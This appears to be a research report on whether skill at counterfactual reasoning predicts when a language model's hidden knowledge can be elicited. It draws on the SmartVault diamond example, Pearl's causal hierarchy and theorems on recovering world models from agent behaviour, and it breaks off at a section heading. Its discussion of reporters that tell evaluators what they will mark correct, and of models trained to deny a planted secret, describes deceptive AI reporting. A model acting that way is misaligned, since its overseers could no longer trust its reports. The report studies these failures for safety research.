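# Does Skill at Counterfactual Reasoning Mark When a Language Model's Hidden Knowledge Can Be Elicited?

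## The question, and the three kinds of causal question behind it

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text from enormous collections of it, and in the process they pick up a lot of information about the world. Latent knowledge is the part of this information that a model can use but does not state, or that its questioners cannot check. Elicitation is any method of getting latent knowledge out of a model, whether by asking it questions, training it further, or reading its internal activity.

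Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would have happened had something been different. One hypothesis, which this report calls the threshold claim, is that skill at this reasoning marks the point at which a model's latent knowledge becomes meaningfully elicitable. The claim is somewhat intuitive, since computing a counterfactual starts with working out facts that nobody observed, and a model that can do that presumably has knowledge worth eliciting.

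### The diamond and the camera

The standard example of latent knowledge comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. The report describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that uses sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge samples of predicted footage, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted footage this model rates highly.

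Some action sequences get a good rating even though the diamond is gone. A thief may have swapped it for a fake, or someone may have tampered with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. Either way, the people watching think the diamond is safe. But the predictor forecast what the doctored camera would show. Christiano and colleagues argue that it could hardly have done so without registering, somewhere in its computation, that the camera no longer showed the room, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering.

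The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this sensible but not enough, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all of them, and because it leaves the owner in a race against the very system that guards the diamond. They would rather ask the system whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. To that end they add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and learns to answer questions in words. (It may learn the wrong lesson and become an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer its evaluator would mark correct instead of the one it believes.)

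A fact can be hidden from one party and plain to another, so *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" to mean latent for whoever is asking. In its example, a drone streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. Both receive the same data, and neither observes the shapes of nearby objects directly. The human can't interpret the laser points, but the drone's software can infer shapes and distances from them. Knowledge can therefore be latent for the human just because the machine has a better model of the world, even if the machine keeps nothing secret and has no extra sensor.

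### Three versions of the claim

The threshold claim combines several lines of work, on causal inference, honest reporting and hidden knowledge in language models, and no single source states it in full. It has three versions of different strengths, each supported or refuted by different evidence.

The claim that counterfactual skill marks when hidden knowledge can be elicited could mean that the skill is necessary for elicitation or that it is sufficient. If it is necessary, latent knowledge can't be elicited from any model that lacks the skill. A single clear case of a model that does badly on counterfactual questions but still reveals something it was hiding would refute this. If the skill is sufficient, elicitation will work on any model that has it. A model that reasons very well about what would have happened but still reports falsely would count against this.

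On the weakest reading, counterfactual skill tends to accompany elicitability, though a model can have either without the other. This reading is the hardest to refute, and I suspect it is also the most likely to mislead. More capable models tend to do better at almost everything, so counterfactual scores and elicitation success could rise together for that reason alone. Counterfactual skill would be a useful sign only if it predicted successful elicitation better than a model's general ability does.

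The word "meaningfully" is also somewhat vague. A defender of the necessity version could dismiss every counterexample by saying that what the weaker model produced was not meaningful knowledge. Stating the purpose of the elicitation beforehand prevents this.

### What elicitation is for

Sometimes the aim is only to retrieve a stored fact. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for facts that a model learned in training rather than from the prompt. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of this knowledge a model holds without expressing it. For each question, it pairs correct answers with plausible wrong ones and calculates the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. An external method can use only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, while an internal method can also use the model's intermediate computations.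 The paper's internal method is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

The experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and three small open-weight models. In every model, the internal method found more knowledge than any external one. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. None of the questions is about causes, and the procedure does not require the model to imagine an alternative course of events.

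A model may also hold back a fact it could easily state. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to act on a particular piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they know it. Because the experimenters planted the secret, they could check any guess about it.

A more ambitious aim is to recover a world model, an agent's internal representation of how its environment works, whether explicit or implicit in its behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show how to do this without examining the agent's internals. They offer the agent either-or goals, observe which branch it pursues, and from many such choices estimate how likely each action is to move the environment from one state to another. Their proof covers agents that behave deterministically and see the whole state of their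 environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. This kind of elicitation yields a table of probabilities and doesn't require the agent to say anything.

The diamond's owner, by contrast, wants an honest answer about a matter she cannot check. An honest answer is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability of being true, even if it is false. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can reward an answer about temperature if it matches the reading. Nobody recorded whether the sun was shining, so they cannot base rewards directly on the truth about sunshine. They have to hope that an AI trained to be honest about temperature will also be honest about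 sunshine. The developers also require the system to stay capable when conditions change, for instance when a jammed wind gauge starts to report "no wind" every day. This rules out the trivial solution of a system that is honest but no longer capable.

I see no reason to expect the same verdict on the threshold claim for all of these aims. Getting the name of an author's spouse from a model's weights is a much less demanding aim than finding out whether to trust the video.

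### Structural causal models

To say what counterfactual skill is, one needs an account of counterfactual questions, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied the one that most of this literature uses. It starts from the structural causal model, a set of equations, with random background inputs, that says how each variable is produced from others. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a package of four things: background variables U, which factors outside the model determine; variables V, which the model explains; a function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution P(U) over the background. Each function has the form

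v ← f(pa, u)

where pa stands for the values of the variable's parents (the other explained variables it directly depends on) and u for the background inputs that affect it. The arrow is an assignment, as in a computer program, and one cannot turn it round. Rain makes the grass wet, and wetting the grass does not make it rain. As long as the equations contain no loops, a setting of the background fixes everything else, so all the uncertainty in the model is uncertainty about U.

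Someone has to choose the variables in a causal model. A commenter on *Causality: a brief introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, illustrated this with a sprinkler that a sensor switches on when it detects a violet cube. If the cube is painted with a fine mix of red and blue, a person sees violet but the sensor does not detect it. The vault has the same problem on a larger scale. Its owner thinks in terms of where the diamond is, but in one case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the predictor has a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. Asking the predictor a causal question in the owner's terms assumes a translation between the two sets of variables.

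### Seeing and doing

A structural causal model can be used to answer three kinds of question, which Pearl arranged as the rungs of a ladder called the causal hierarchy. The first rung is seeing, which covers questions such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. The second is doing, which covers questions such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. The third is imagining that things had gone differently, which covers questions such as whether the aspirin I took was what made my headache go away.

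Seeing and doing differ in a model with one coin. Let U be a fair coin, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let the equations be X = U and Y = U. Someone who sees X = 1 can conclude that the coin came up heads and therefore that Y = 1, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1.

Now suppose someone sets X to 1. Pearl writes this as do(X = 1), which means replacing the equation for X with the constant 1 and leaving the rest of the model alone. Setting X to 1, unlike seeing that X = 1, gives no evidence about the coin. Y still copies the coin, and the coin is still fair, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/2.

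The gap can be wide enough to reverse a medical decision. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant people tend to have high blood pressure, and doctors tend to prescribe a certain drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant people and harms the rest. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did. Yet 74% of the people who were prescribed the drug and took it survive, compared with 32% of those who did not take it, because doctors mostly give it to resistant people.

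### Imagining otherwise

A counterfactual is a rung-three question: given what did happen, what would have happened had something been different? Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a procedure for answering it in three steps, which he names abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the background from what actually happened.
2. Change the cause, by replacing its equation with the hypothetical value.
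3. Recompute the outcome, with the inferred background held in place.

Let X and U be independent fair coins, and let Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. The four possible cases are equally likely.

| X | U | Y as it happened | Y with X set to 0 | Y with X set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

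Suppose we observe X = 1 and Y = 1, and want to know whether Y would still have been 1 if X had been 0. Only the third row fits the observation, so U must be 0. Setting X to 0 and keeping U at 0 gives Y = 0 xor 0 = 0, so Y would certainly have been 0.

An experiment on X would never have revealed this. Y comes up 1 half the time whether X is set to 0 or 1, so on rung two X appears to have no effect. A rival model in which Y copies U would produce the same observations and experimental results but give the opposite counterfactual answer. In that model, Y = 1 means U = 1, so Y would have been 1 regardless of X. Bareinboim and colleagues give a version of this example in which a patient took a treatment and died. In one model the patient would have died anyway, in the other the treatment caused the death, and no trial could distinguish the two models. They also prove that such gaps between the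 rungs are the normal case.

Evidence often narrows down the background conditions without settling them. *What is a Counterfactual*, an introductory essay on the causal hierarchy, gives the example of a game in which a player wins if her guess is within one of a die roll. She guesses 2 and loses, so the die must show 4, 5 or 6. Had she guessed 4, she would have won on two of those three rolls. Without knowing that she lost, we would put the chance of winning with a 4 at 1/2 instead of 2/3. The extra sixth comes entirely from the inference about the hidden die, and it disappears if the dealer would have thrown differently in response to a different guess. So the person answering has to know what stays the same in the imagined world, as well as the odds.

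In English, these questions are easy to confuse with rung-one questions. Pearl illustrates this with two sentences from the philosophical literature. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". In the first, we take Kennedy's death as given and add the evidence that Oswald didn't kill him, while in the second we imagine history without Oswald's act, so Kennedy may or may not die.

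The vault example has a similar pair of sentences. Suppose the screen shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has doctored the feed, and that doctoring the feed does not move the diamond. A thief has taken the diamond and doctored the feed. "If nobody tampered with the camera, the diamond is there" is true, given what is on the screen. "If nobody had tampered with the camera, it would have shown a diamond" is false, since it would have shown an empty pedestal. The second sentence is the useful one for the owner. Without tampering, the camera would have shown a diamond if and only if the diamond was there, so an honest answer to the counterfactual reveals that latent fact.

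This is about as good a case for the threshold claim as the theory alone provides, but it has a gap. The predictor finds out about the diamond entirely in the first step, when it infers the hidden state of the room from what it has seen. That step is ordinary probabilistic inference. *What is a Counterfactual* notes, in a reply to a reader, that it does not differ in concept from any other conditioning on evidence. A system that has got that far could say "the diamond is gone" without changing a cause or recomputing an outcome. So counterfactual skill includes the ability to infer hidden facts, but a system could have that ability without counterfactual skill. The three steps also don't require a system to report what it has computed.

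### Three things people call counterfactuals

The counterfactuals so far have been questions about the world. A language model answers one when a user describes the two coins and asks what Y would have been. In its plainest form, the threshold claim is about the skill of answering such questions.

Researchers also ask a model counterfactual questions about itself. *Looking Inward* (2024) asks a model to predict some property of the response it would give to a prompt, such as the second character, and then runs the prompt to check. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), the model classifies a text, then proposes an altered version that it would have classified the other way. The experimenters show the altered text to the same model in a fresh conversation to see whether the classification flips. These questions have a practical advantage over questions about dead patients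 because researchers can check the answers by rerunning the model.

Another kind of causal question is about changes that an experimenter makes to a model or its input. These don't require the model to answer a counterfactual question. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes activation patching, in which a researcher runs a network on "The managers", saves the activation of one component, and inserts it into a run on "The manager". If this shifts the network's prediction from "is" towards "are", the component carries information about grammatical number. The counterfactual is the inserted value, which the component would not have taken on its own. Little abduction is needed, because the experimenter can read every input and activation directly.

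Patching therefore works on models that could not discuss hypotheticals. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside networks, includes GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. GPT-2 Small answers only 6% of the benchmark's simple multiple-choice questions correctly. But when it is given an unfinished sentence in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands an apple to somebody, it supplies the other person's name 92% of the time, which is often enough for researchers to study how it picks the name. Mueller and colleagues do advise that a model should "perform well on counterfactuals" before anyone analyses it this way. They mean that it should answer correctly on the altered inputs, though the phrase could easily be misread as requiring rung-three reasoning.

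A single experiment can mix these uses. In *Would This Change Your Answer*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt and observing what changes. The edits are the experimenters' counterfactuals. They then had AI agents predict the results, and found that agents with tools for reading the studied model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Those predictions are counterfactual answers about the world, in this case about another model, and a high score would have been evidence of the agents' skill, not the studied model's.

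## What an agent's behaviour reveals about its model of the world

No experiment can distinguish the machine in which Y = X xor U from one in which Y copies U, although a counterfactual question has opposite answers in the two. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that data from one rung of the causal hierarchy almost always leave the higher rungs undetermined (the causal hierarchy theorem). The theorem bears on elicitation because anyone who studies an AI system from outside is in much the same position as the experimenter, and has to infer what the system believes from what it does.

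### The causal hierarchy theorem

The theorem concerns causal models in which one rung collapses to the rung below. For a given model, rung three collapses to rung two if every model that matches it on all experiments also matches it on all counterfactuals. Experiments would then be enough to answer any counterfactual question, since one could construct any model that fits them and read the answers off it. Rung two collapses to rung one if every model that matches the given model on all observations also matches it on all experiments. According to the theorem, the causal models with either collapse form a set of measure zero. Roughly, a causal model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

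The two machines show what happens without a collapse. In both, X and U are independent fair coins, and nobody can see U.

| Question | Y = X xor U | Y = U |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is each of the four combinations of X and Y? | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| How likely is Y = 1 after someone sets X to 0? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How likely is Y = 1 after someone sets X to 1? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How likely is X = 1 after someone sets Y to 0 or to 1? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
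| Given X = 1 and Y = 1, how likely is it that Y would have been 1 had X been 0? | 0 | 1 |

Only the last row differs, and the first four cover everything anyone could learn by watching the machines or experimenting on X and Y.

Intermediate answers are possible too. If a hidden switch makes the machine copy U with probability 0.3 and take the xor otherwise, the observations and experimental results stay the same, but the answer to the counterfactual question becomes 0.3. Changing that probability can give any answer from 0 to 1, so in this case the experiments don't even narrow the range.

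Collapses do exist, for example when X is a fair coin and Y copies X. An experimenter finds that Y is always 1 after she sets X to 1 and always 0 after she sets X to 0. No hidden variable can be making a difference, so the counterfactuals follow from the experiments. Models like this have measure zero because any randomness in the link from X to Y prevents the collapse. But that is a fact about a mathematical space, and people build many devices, such as light switches, to work with as little randomness as possible. The theorem also limits only what follows from data. Someone who opened the machine and traced the wiring would know straight away which of the two it was.

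### Why text is more than rung-one data

The theorem may seem to imply that a language model can never get beyond rung one, because it learns by predicting text that other people wrote and performs no experiments during that training.

This argument confuses data about words with the information they convey. Which word follows which is a rung-one fact about text. But the text includes reports of clinical trials, which are rung-two information about medicine, and accident reports with rung-three judgements, such as that a crash would not have happened if the brakes had worked. It also includes manuals and textbooks that describe mechanisms directly. A model trained on the sentence "the machine outputs 1 when the two coins differ" has been given the structural equation, and the answers to questions on all three rungs follow from that equation and the fairness of the coins.

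Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. Much of causal inference consists of finding assumptions that, combined with data from a lower rung, permit conclusions about a higher one. A language model could learn such assumptions from text, as a student does.

The theorem does rule out getting a counterfactual answer without any information about how the machine works inside. If neither the training text nor the prompt contains such information, the model has no latent knowledge of the answer, however well it reasons. Failing such a question is therefore not evidence of whether the model can be made to reveal what it does know.

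### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

An agent's behaviour reveals a model of the world if the agent could not behave that way without one. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind. The paper describes the environment with a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a graph with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes. Such a network is enough to answer every rung-one and rung-two question about its variables. The agent observes some or none of the variables, makes a single decision, and then gets a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into decisions.

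Next, someone changes the environment with what Richens and Everitt call a local intervention, which alters a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant, adding a fixed amount, or turning every yes into a no. They may also pick among several interventions by a lottery with stated odds. The agent knows which intervention or lottery applies, but it can't retrain before deciding.

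The agent's regret is the difference between the expected payoff of the best possible policy and that of its own. It satisfies a regret bound δ if, under every one of these interventions,

expected payoff of the agent's policy ≥ expected payoff of the best policy − δ.

With δ = 0 the agent always acts optimally.

An observer can infer probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose an AI guards the diamond in the vault and must bet, without seeing anything, on whether the diamond is on its pedestal. It wins 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. An observer wants to know how likely the diamond is to be there when someone switches on the lights. She offers the AI bets under a lottery. With probability q, someone only switches on the lights, and with probability 1 − q, someone switches on the lights and removes the diamond.

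Suppose the true probability that the diamond is there is 0.8 when the lights are on and no one removes it. Under the lottery, that probability becomes 0.8q, so an optimal agent bets that the diamond is there when 0.8q exceeds 1/2, or q exceeds 0.625. The observer doesn't know the 0.8. She tries many values of q, finds that the bet changes at 0.625, and calculates 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. When she repeats the procedure with someone switching the lights off, the bet changes at about 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.6. Since the two probabilities differ, the lights affect the diamond, and she draws an arrow from the lights to the diamond.

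The same method works for other payoffs. Let G be the amount by which the agent's preferred option beats the alternative under the intervention of interest, and let L be the amount by which it loses to the alternative under the comparison intervention. The agent is indifferent at the value q\* where the two balance:

q\* G = (1 − q\*) L, so G = L (1 − q\*) / q\*.

The observer knows L because she knows the payoffs and the comparison intervention fixes every relevant variable. She infers q\* from the agent's choices and then calculates G, which gives her the unknown probability. In the vault, L is 1 and G is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, the difference between a 0.8 and a 0.2 chance of winning.

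For larger graphs, the procedure works backwards from the payoff. The observer starts with the variables that affect the payoff directly and holds the others fixed, so that each query leaves a single unknown. Once she has those probabilities, she moves on to the causes of those variables, then to their causes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent that can keep control of its payoff through all kinds of disturbances must have learned how the variables upstream of the payoff affect it, and how the variables upstream of those affect them.

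Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all environments of this type, the optimal policies determine the whole causal graph and all its probabilities, for every variable that influences the payoff. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the payoff varies but not its average. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the observer gets an approximate network. Some weak causal links may be missing, and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct network is enough to find policies with low regret.

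### What the proof assumes

The observer must know the list of variables and the payoff function in advance, and she must be able to find out what the agent would do under any intervention. The agent must also do well under all of these interventions. No real system is likely to meet that standard in a sizeable environment, though Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the network.

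Their proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its payoff. This is true of a bet on the diamond, but not of a factory robot that moves and transforms the things it works on. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions change their environment. Their algorithm also lets an observer add causal knowledge she already has, and they test it in settings with one agent and with several.

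Another limitation is that the procedure recovers only general relationships, such as how likely the diamond is to be in the vault when the lights are on. The vault's owner can't learn from it alone whether the diamond is there tonight.

The agent doesn't have to say anything or answer a counterfactual question for its model to be recovered. Recovery is possible because the agent is robust under interventions, which is a rung-two ability. Richens and Everitt place their theorem on that rung. They show that the optimal policies determine the answer to every question about interventions, but don't claim the same for counterfactuals.

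Suppose an agent bets on Y and acts optimally whatever anyone does to X or Y. The two machines give the same chances under every intervention, so the best bets are also the same, and the agent can be perfectly robust without having any view on whether the machine copies U or takes the xor. An observer who ran the recovery procedure would get the same network in either case, with two unconnected fair coins. So the procedure could extract all of this agent's causal knowledge even though the agent could not say what Y would have been.

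If robust behaviour requires a causal model, an agent can't become robust when its training data leave the causal model undetermined. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier trained on a large sample of features and labels. It can learn how often each combination occurs, but generally not whether the labels cause the features or the other way round, which it needs to know to adapt when someone intervenes on either. Here the causal hierarchy theorem limits what the agent can learn from its data, rather than what an observer can learn.

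### Agents with long-term goals

An agent can reveal its model of the world by being robust to changes in its environment, or by being competent at long tasks in an environment that stays the same. Richens and colleagues give the agent either-or goals to recover the probability that an action moves the environment from one state to another.

The observer gives the agent a goal that makes its first move a choice between two predictions. Suppose an action leads to a target state with probability 0.35. The agent can achieve the goal either by pressing the left button and then reaching the target at most k times in 20 tries of the action, or by pressing the right button and then reaching it more than k times. An optimal agent presses right when k is 6, because more than 6 successes are more likely than not, and left when k is 7. The observer concludes that about 7 in 20 tries succeed, a probability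 of 0.35.

The agent doesn't need to be optimal. Let δ now be a failure rate, so that the agent achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability, and let n be the greatest number of steps in the goals it can handle. If the true probability is P, Richens and colleagues show that the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, this gives 0.1 with goals of 51 steps and 0.05 with goals of 201 steps. If the agent falls short by up to a fifth (δ = 0.2), the first figure rises only to about 0.11. The behaviour of a somewhat unreliable agent can therefore still reveal an accurate model, if the agent can pursue long goals. An agent that optimises only the next state need not have a model, and Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could extract one from its policy.

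They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the assumption behind the bound. The average error was still low, and it shrank with longer goals at about the rate the theorem predicts.

Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough. An optimal agent is offered a choice between getting one success and getting a run of s failures, where each try succeeds with unknown probability p. It should choose the failures when (1 − p)^s is greater than p. Two such choices can determine p quite closely. If the agent prefers three failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row, then p must lie between about 0.28 and 0.32.

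His extension to agents that act randomly holds only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two options does at least half as well as the best policy, but its choices give the observer no information.

The extension to environments that the agent can't fully see is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the observer states the goals in terms of the true hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. The goals have no time limit, so moving at random after the first move is an optimal strategy. Only the first move depends on what the agent knows, because it has to judge which outcome is more likely. If the observer stated the goals in terms of what the agent can see, an optimal agent would no longer need to know the hidden dynamics. Cifuentes adds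 that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

These theorems show that an agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Richens and colleagues decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows. They also note that their method may underestimate the model of an agent that plans badly, in which case probing its internal activations might reveal more.

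The method also recovers the actual dynamics of the environment, whereas elicitation often aims to find out what a system believes, whether true or false. Richens and colleagues have a variant that assumes the agent acts competently according to its own model. The same algorithm then returns that model, including any mistakes.

Comparing the two families of results suggests that different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. To reach a new goal, an agent needs to predict the next state from the current state and its own action, but it doesn't need to know which of two things it observes at the same moment causes the other. It does need to know this to cope with someone interfering with one of them. Neither ability requires counterfactual knowledge (rung three).

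### A medical AI with two possible models

The theorems so far let the observer query the agent very widely. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much she can infer from only watching the agent in one environment. They assume the agent has an internal structural causal model and chooses the decision that is best on average according to this model. A belief is any probability that follows from the model. They call the agent grounded if its beliefs about the effects of each decision match what happens in the environment where the observer watched it.

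Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its patients come in five equally common types that nobody can tell apart. The AI is grounded, so it knows exactly how often each treatment works. Some patients then start taking a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The table shows two internal models the AI might have, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one.

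| Patient type | Blood pressure without the second drug | Outcome under A / B without the second drug | With the second drug, first model: A / B | With the second drug, second model: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | unhealthy | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | unhealthy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | healthy | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | unhealthy | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
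| Average | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

The models agree on everything until the second drug is available, when an AI with the first model prescribes B and an AI with the second model prescribes A. The models differ only on patients of types 2, 3 and 5, who never had healthy blood pressure in the original environment, so nothing the AI did there could have revealed what it expected for them.

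Bellot and colleagues calculate how much an observer can infer about an AI's beliefs from its behaviour. With the second drug, the AI could believe that B does better than A by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4. Before the observer watched it, the range was from −1 to 1, so she has learned something, but not enough to rule out either treatment. She can sometimes narrow the range further, especially if the condition that the change imposes was already common in the original environment, or if she has watched the AI in several environments. If she knows that something has changed but not how, she can't rule out any decision.

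This fits the earlier theorems. An observer can reconstruct an agent's causal model from its responses to every intervention, but not from its behaviour in a single environment. In the medical example, the missing information is on rung two. A trial of both treatments in patients who take the second drug would show which model was true, and the AI's prescriptions for those patients would show which model it had.

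### Beliefs about fairness

Bellot and colleagues then consider beliefs that are counterfactual by definition. Following a well-known proposal, they call a decision fair to someone if it would have led to the same outcome had the person belonged to a different group, for instance had an applicant been a man instead of a woman. A decision's fairness gap is the average outcome that people in a baseline group would have had as members of the other group, minus their actual average outcome. The relevant quantity is the size of this gap in the AI's own model.

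If the baseline group's observed average outcome is a, on a scale from 0 to 1, the observed behaviour is consistent with any gap from −a to 1 − a. For example, if a is 0.7, the gap could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so an observer can never conclude from this behaviour either that the AI regards its decision as unfair or that it regards it as close to fair.

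The gap between rungs two and three is only part of the problem here. The AI's beliefs have to match the results of experiments on its decision, but nobody has experimented on the group. If there are only two groups, such an experiment would settle the question. Suppose half the applicants are in each group, with an average outcome of 0.7 in the baseline group and 0.5 in the other. An experimenter puts every applicant in the other group, perhaps by changing what the application form states, and the overall average is 0.6. Applicants who were already in the other group still average 0.5, so those moved from the baseline group must average 0.7. That is the same as before, so the fairness gap is zero.

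In symbols, if z₀ is the baseline group and z₁ the other,

average of Y for z₀ under do(z₁) = [E(Y | do(z₁)) − P(z₁) E(Y | z₁)] / P(z₀).

An AI whose beliefs also matched this experiment would have to agree. The calculation fails with three groups, because one equation would then contain two unknown averages. It also assumes that any other applicant information the comparison holds fixed doesn't depend on the group. Within those limits, the fairness result is due at least as much to a missing experiment as to a limit on what experiments can show.

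### Beliefs about harm

Experiments don't solve the observer's problem in the case of harm. Under the definition Bellot and colleagues use, a decision harms someone if it leads to a bad outcome and a baseline decision would have led to a good one. The expected harm is the proportion of people for whom this is true under the AI's own model.

Trials of the two decisions give two numbers: the success rate p under the decision and the success rate q under the baseline. Let h be the proportion of people harmed and s the proportion who would do well either way. Everyone who does well under the baseline is in one of these two groups, so h + s = q. Because s can't be larger than p, h must be at least q − p, and it can't be negative. The people harmed all do well under the baseline, so h is at most q. They all do badly under the decision, so h is also at most 1 − p. Altogether,

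max(0, q − p) ≤ h ≤ min(q, 1 − p).

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. The decision could rescue 10% of patients and hurt nobody, or rescue 40% and hurt 30%. Two AIs could disagree about which of these is true, and both would still choose the decision every time because 0.7 is more than 0.6. Further trials of the two decisions on the same kind of patient wouldn't show which AI is right.

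The preprint of Bellot and colleagues gives different bounds for this quantity, max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q), which don't match the paper's own definition. They are the bounds on s, the proportion of people who do well either way. For example, a decision can't harm anyone relative to itself, but with p = q = 0.7 the printed formula would put that harm at 0.4 or more. The paper's broader conclusion, that behaviour constrains beliefs about harm without fixing them, also follows from the correct bounds.

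The two machines lie at opposite ends of these bounds. If X = 1 is the decision, X = 0 the baseline and Y = 1 the good outcome, then p and q are both 1/2 and the harm lies between 0 and 1/2. In the machine that copies U, the decision never changes the outcome, so the harm is 0. In the xor machine, the decision turns a good outcome into a bad one whenever U is 1, so the harm is 1/2.

More detailed information can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test splits the patients into two equal groups. In the first group, the decision always works and the baseline works 40% of the time. In the second, the decision works 40% of the time and the baseline 80%. The overall rates are still 0.7 and 0.6, but now we know that nobody in the first group is harmed and that between 40% and 60% of the second group are, so the overall harm is between 0.2 and 0.3. An observer who watches a grounded AI treat both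 groups can infer that its belief about the harm falls in the same range.

One way to make an AI's beliefs about harm visible in its behaviour is to give it a reason to act on them. Suppose its payoff is the success rate minus a penalty w for each unit of harm. It then chooses the decision over the baseline as long as 0.7 − wh is greater than 0.6, where h is the harm it believes the decision causes. An AI that believes the harm is 0.3 switches to the baseline when w passes one third, while an AI that believes the harm is zero never switches. But nobody sees both outcomes for the same patient, so nobody can calculate this payoff from records and train the AI on it directly. The observer would have to instruct the AI to avoid harm and trust it to apply its own beliefs, which is much like asking it what they are.

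### Which knowledge needs a counterfactual question

These results count against the claim that counterfactual skill is generally necessary for elicitation. An observer can recover causal graphs and transition probabilities from an agent's choices without asking it to imagine anything, and the agent that bets on the two machines can reveal everything it knows while having no opinion about what would have happened. However, the agents in these proofs are idealised and far more consistent than a language model. The theorems show what is possible in principle, and experiments are needed to show whether something similar can be done with real models.

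Counterfactual skill is still necessary, almost by definition, for eliciting beliefs that are themselves counterfactual, such as whether a treatment hurt the patients it failed to save. An AI that can't work out what would have happened has no such belief to report. Watching the AI choose between treatments may never reveal these beliefs, so someone who wants to know them will probably have to ask the AI or find a way to read them from its internal activity.

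This doesn't support the claim that the skill is sufficient for eliciting hidden knowledge. The two AIs that disagree about harm could both be excellent at counterfactual reasoning and would still prescribe the same actions.

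## Why a model that knows may still not report honestly

Skill at counterfactual reasoning may not be sufficient for a model to tell its questioners what it knows. In the vault example, Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of elicitation only if the model understood the question and knew better. They accept, as one kind of evidence of understanding, that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the matter. They worry that such a model could still report that the diamond is safe when it is not.

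### Two reporters that fit the same data

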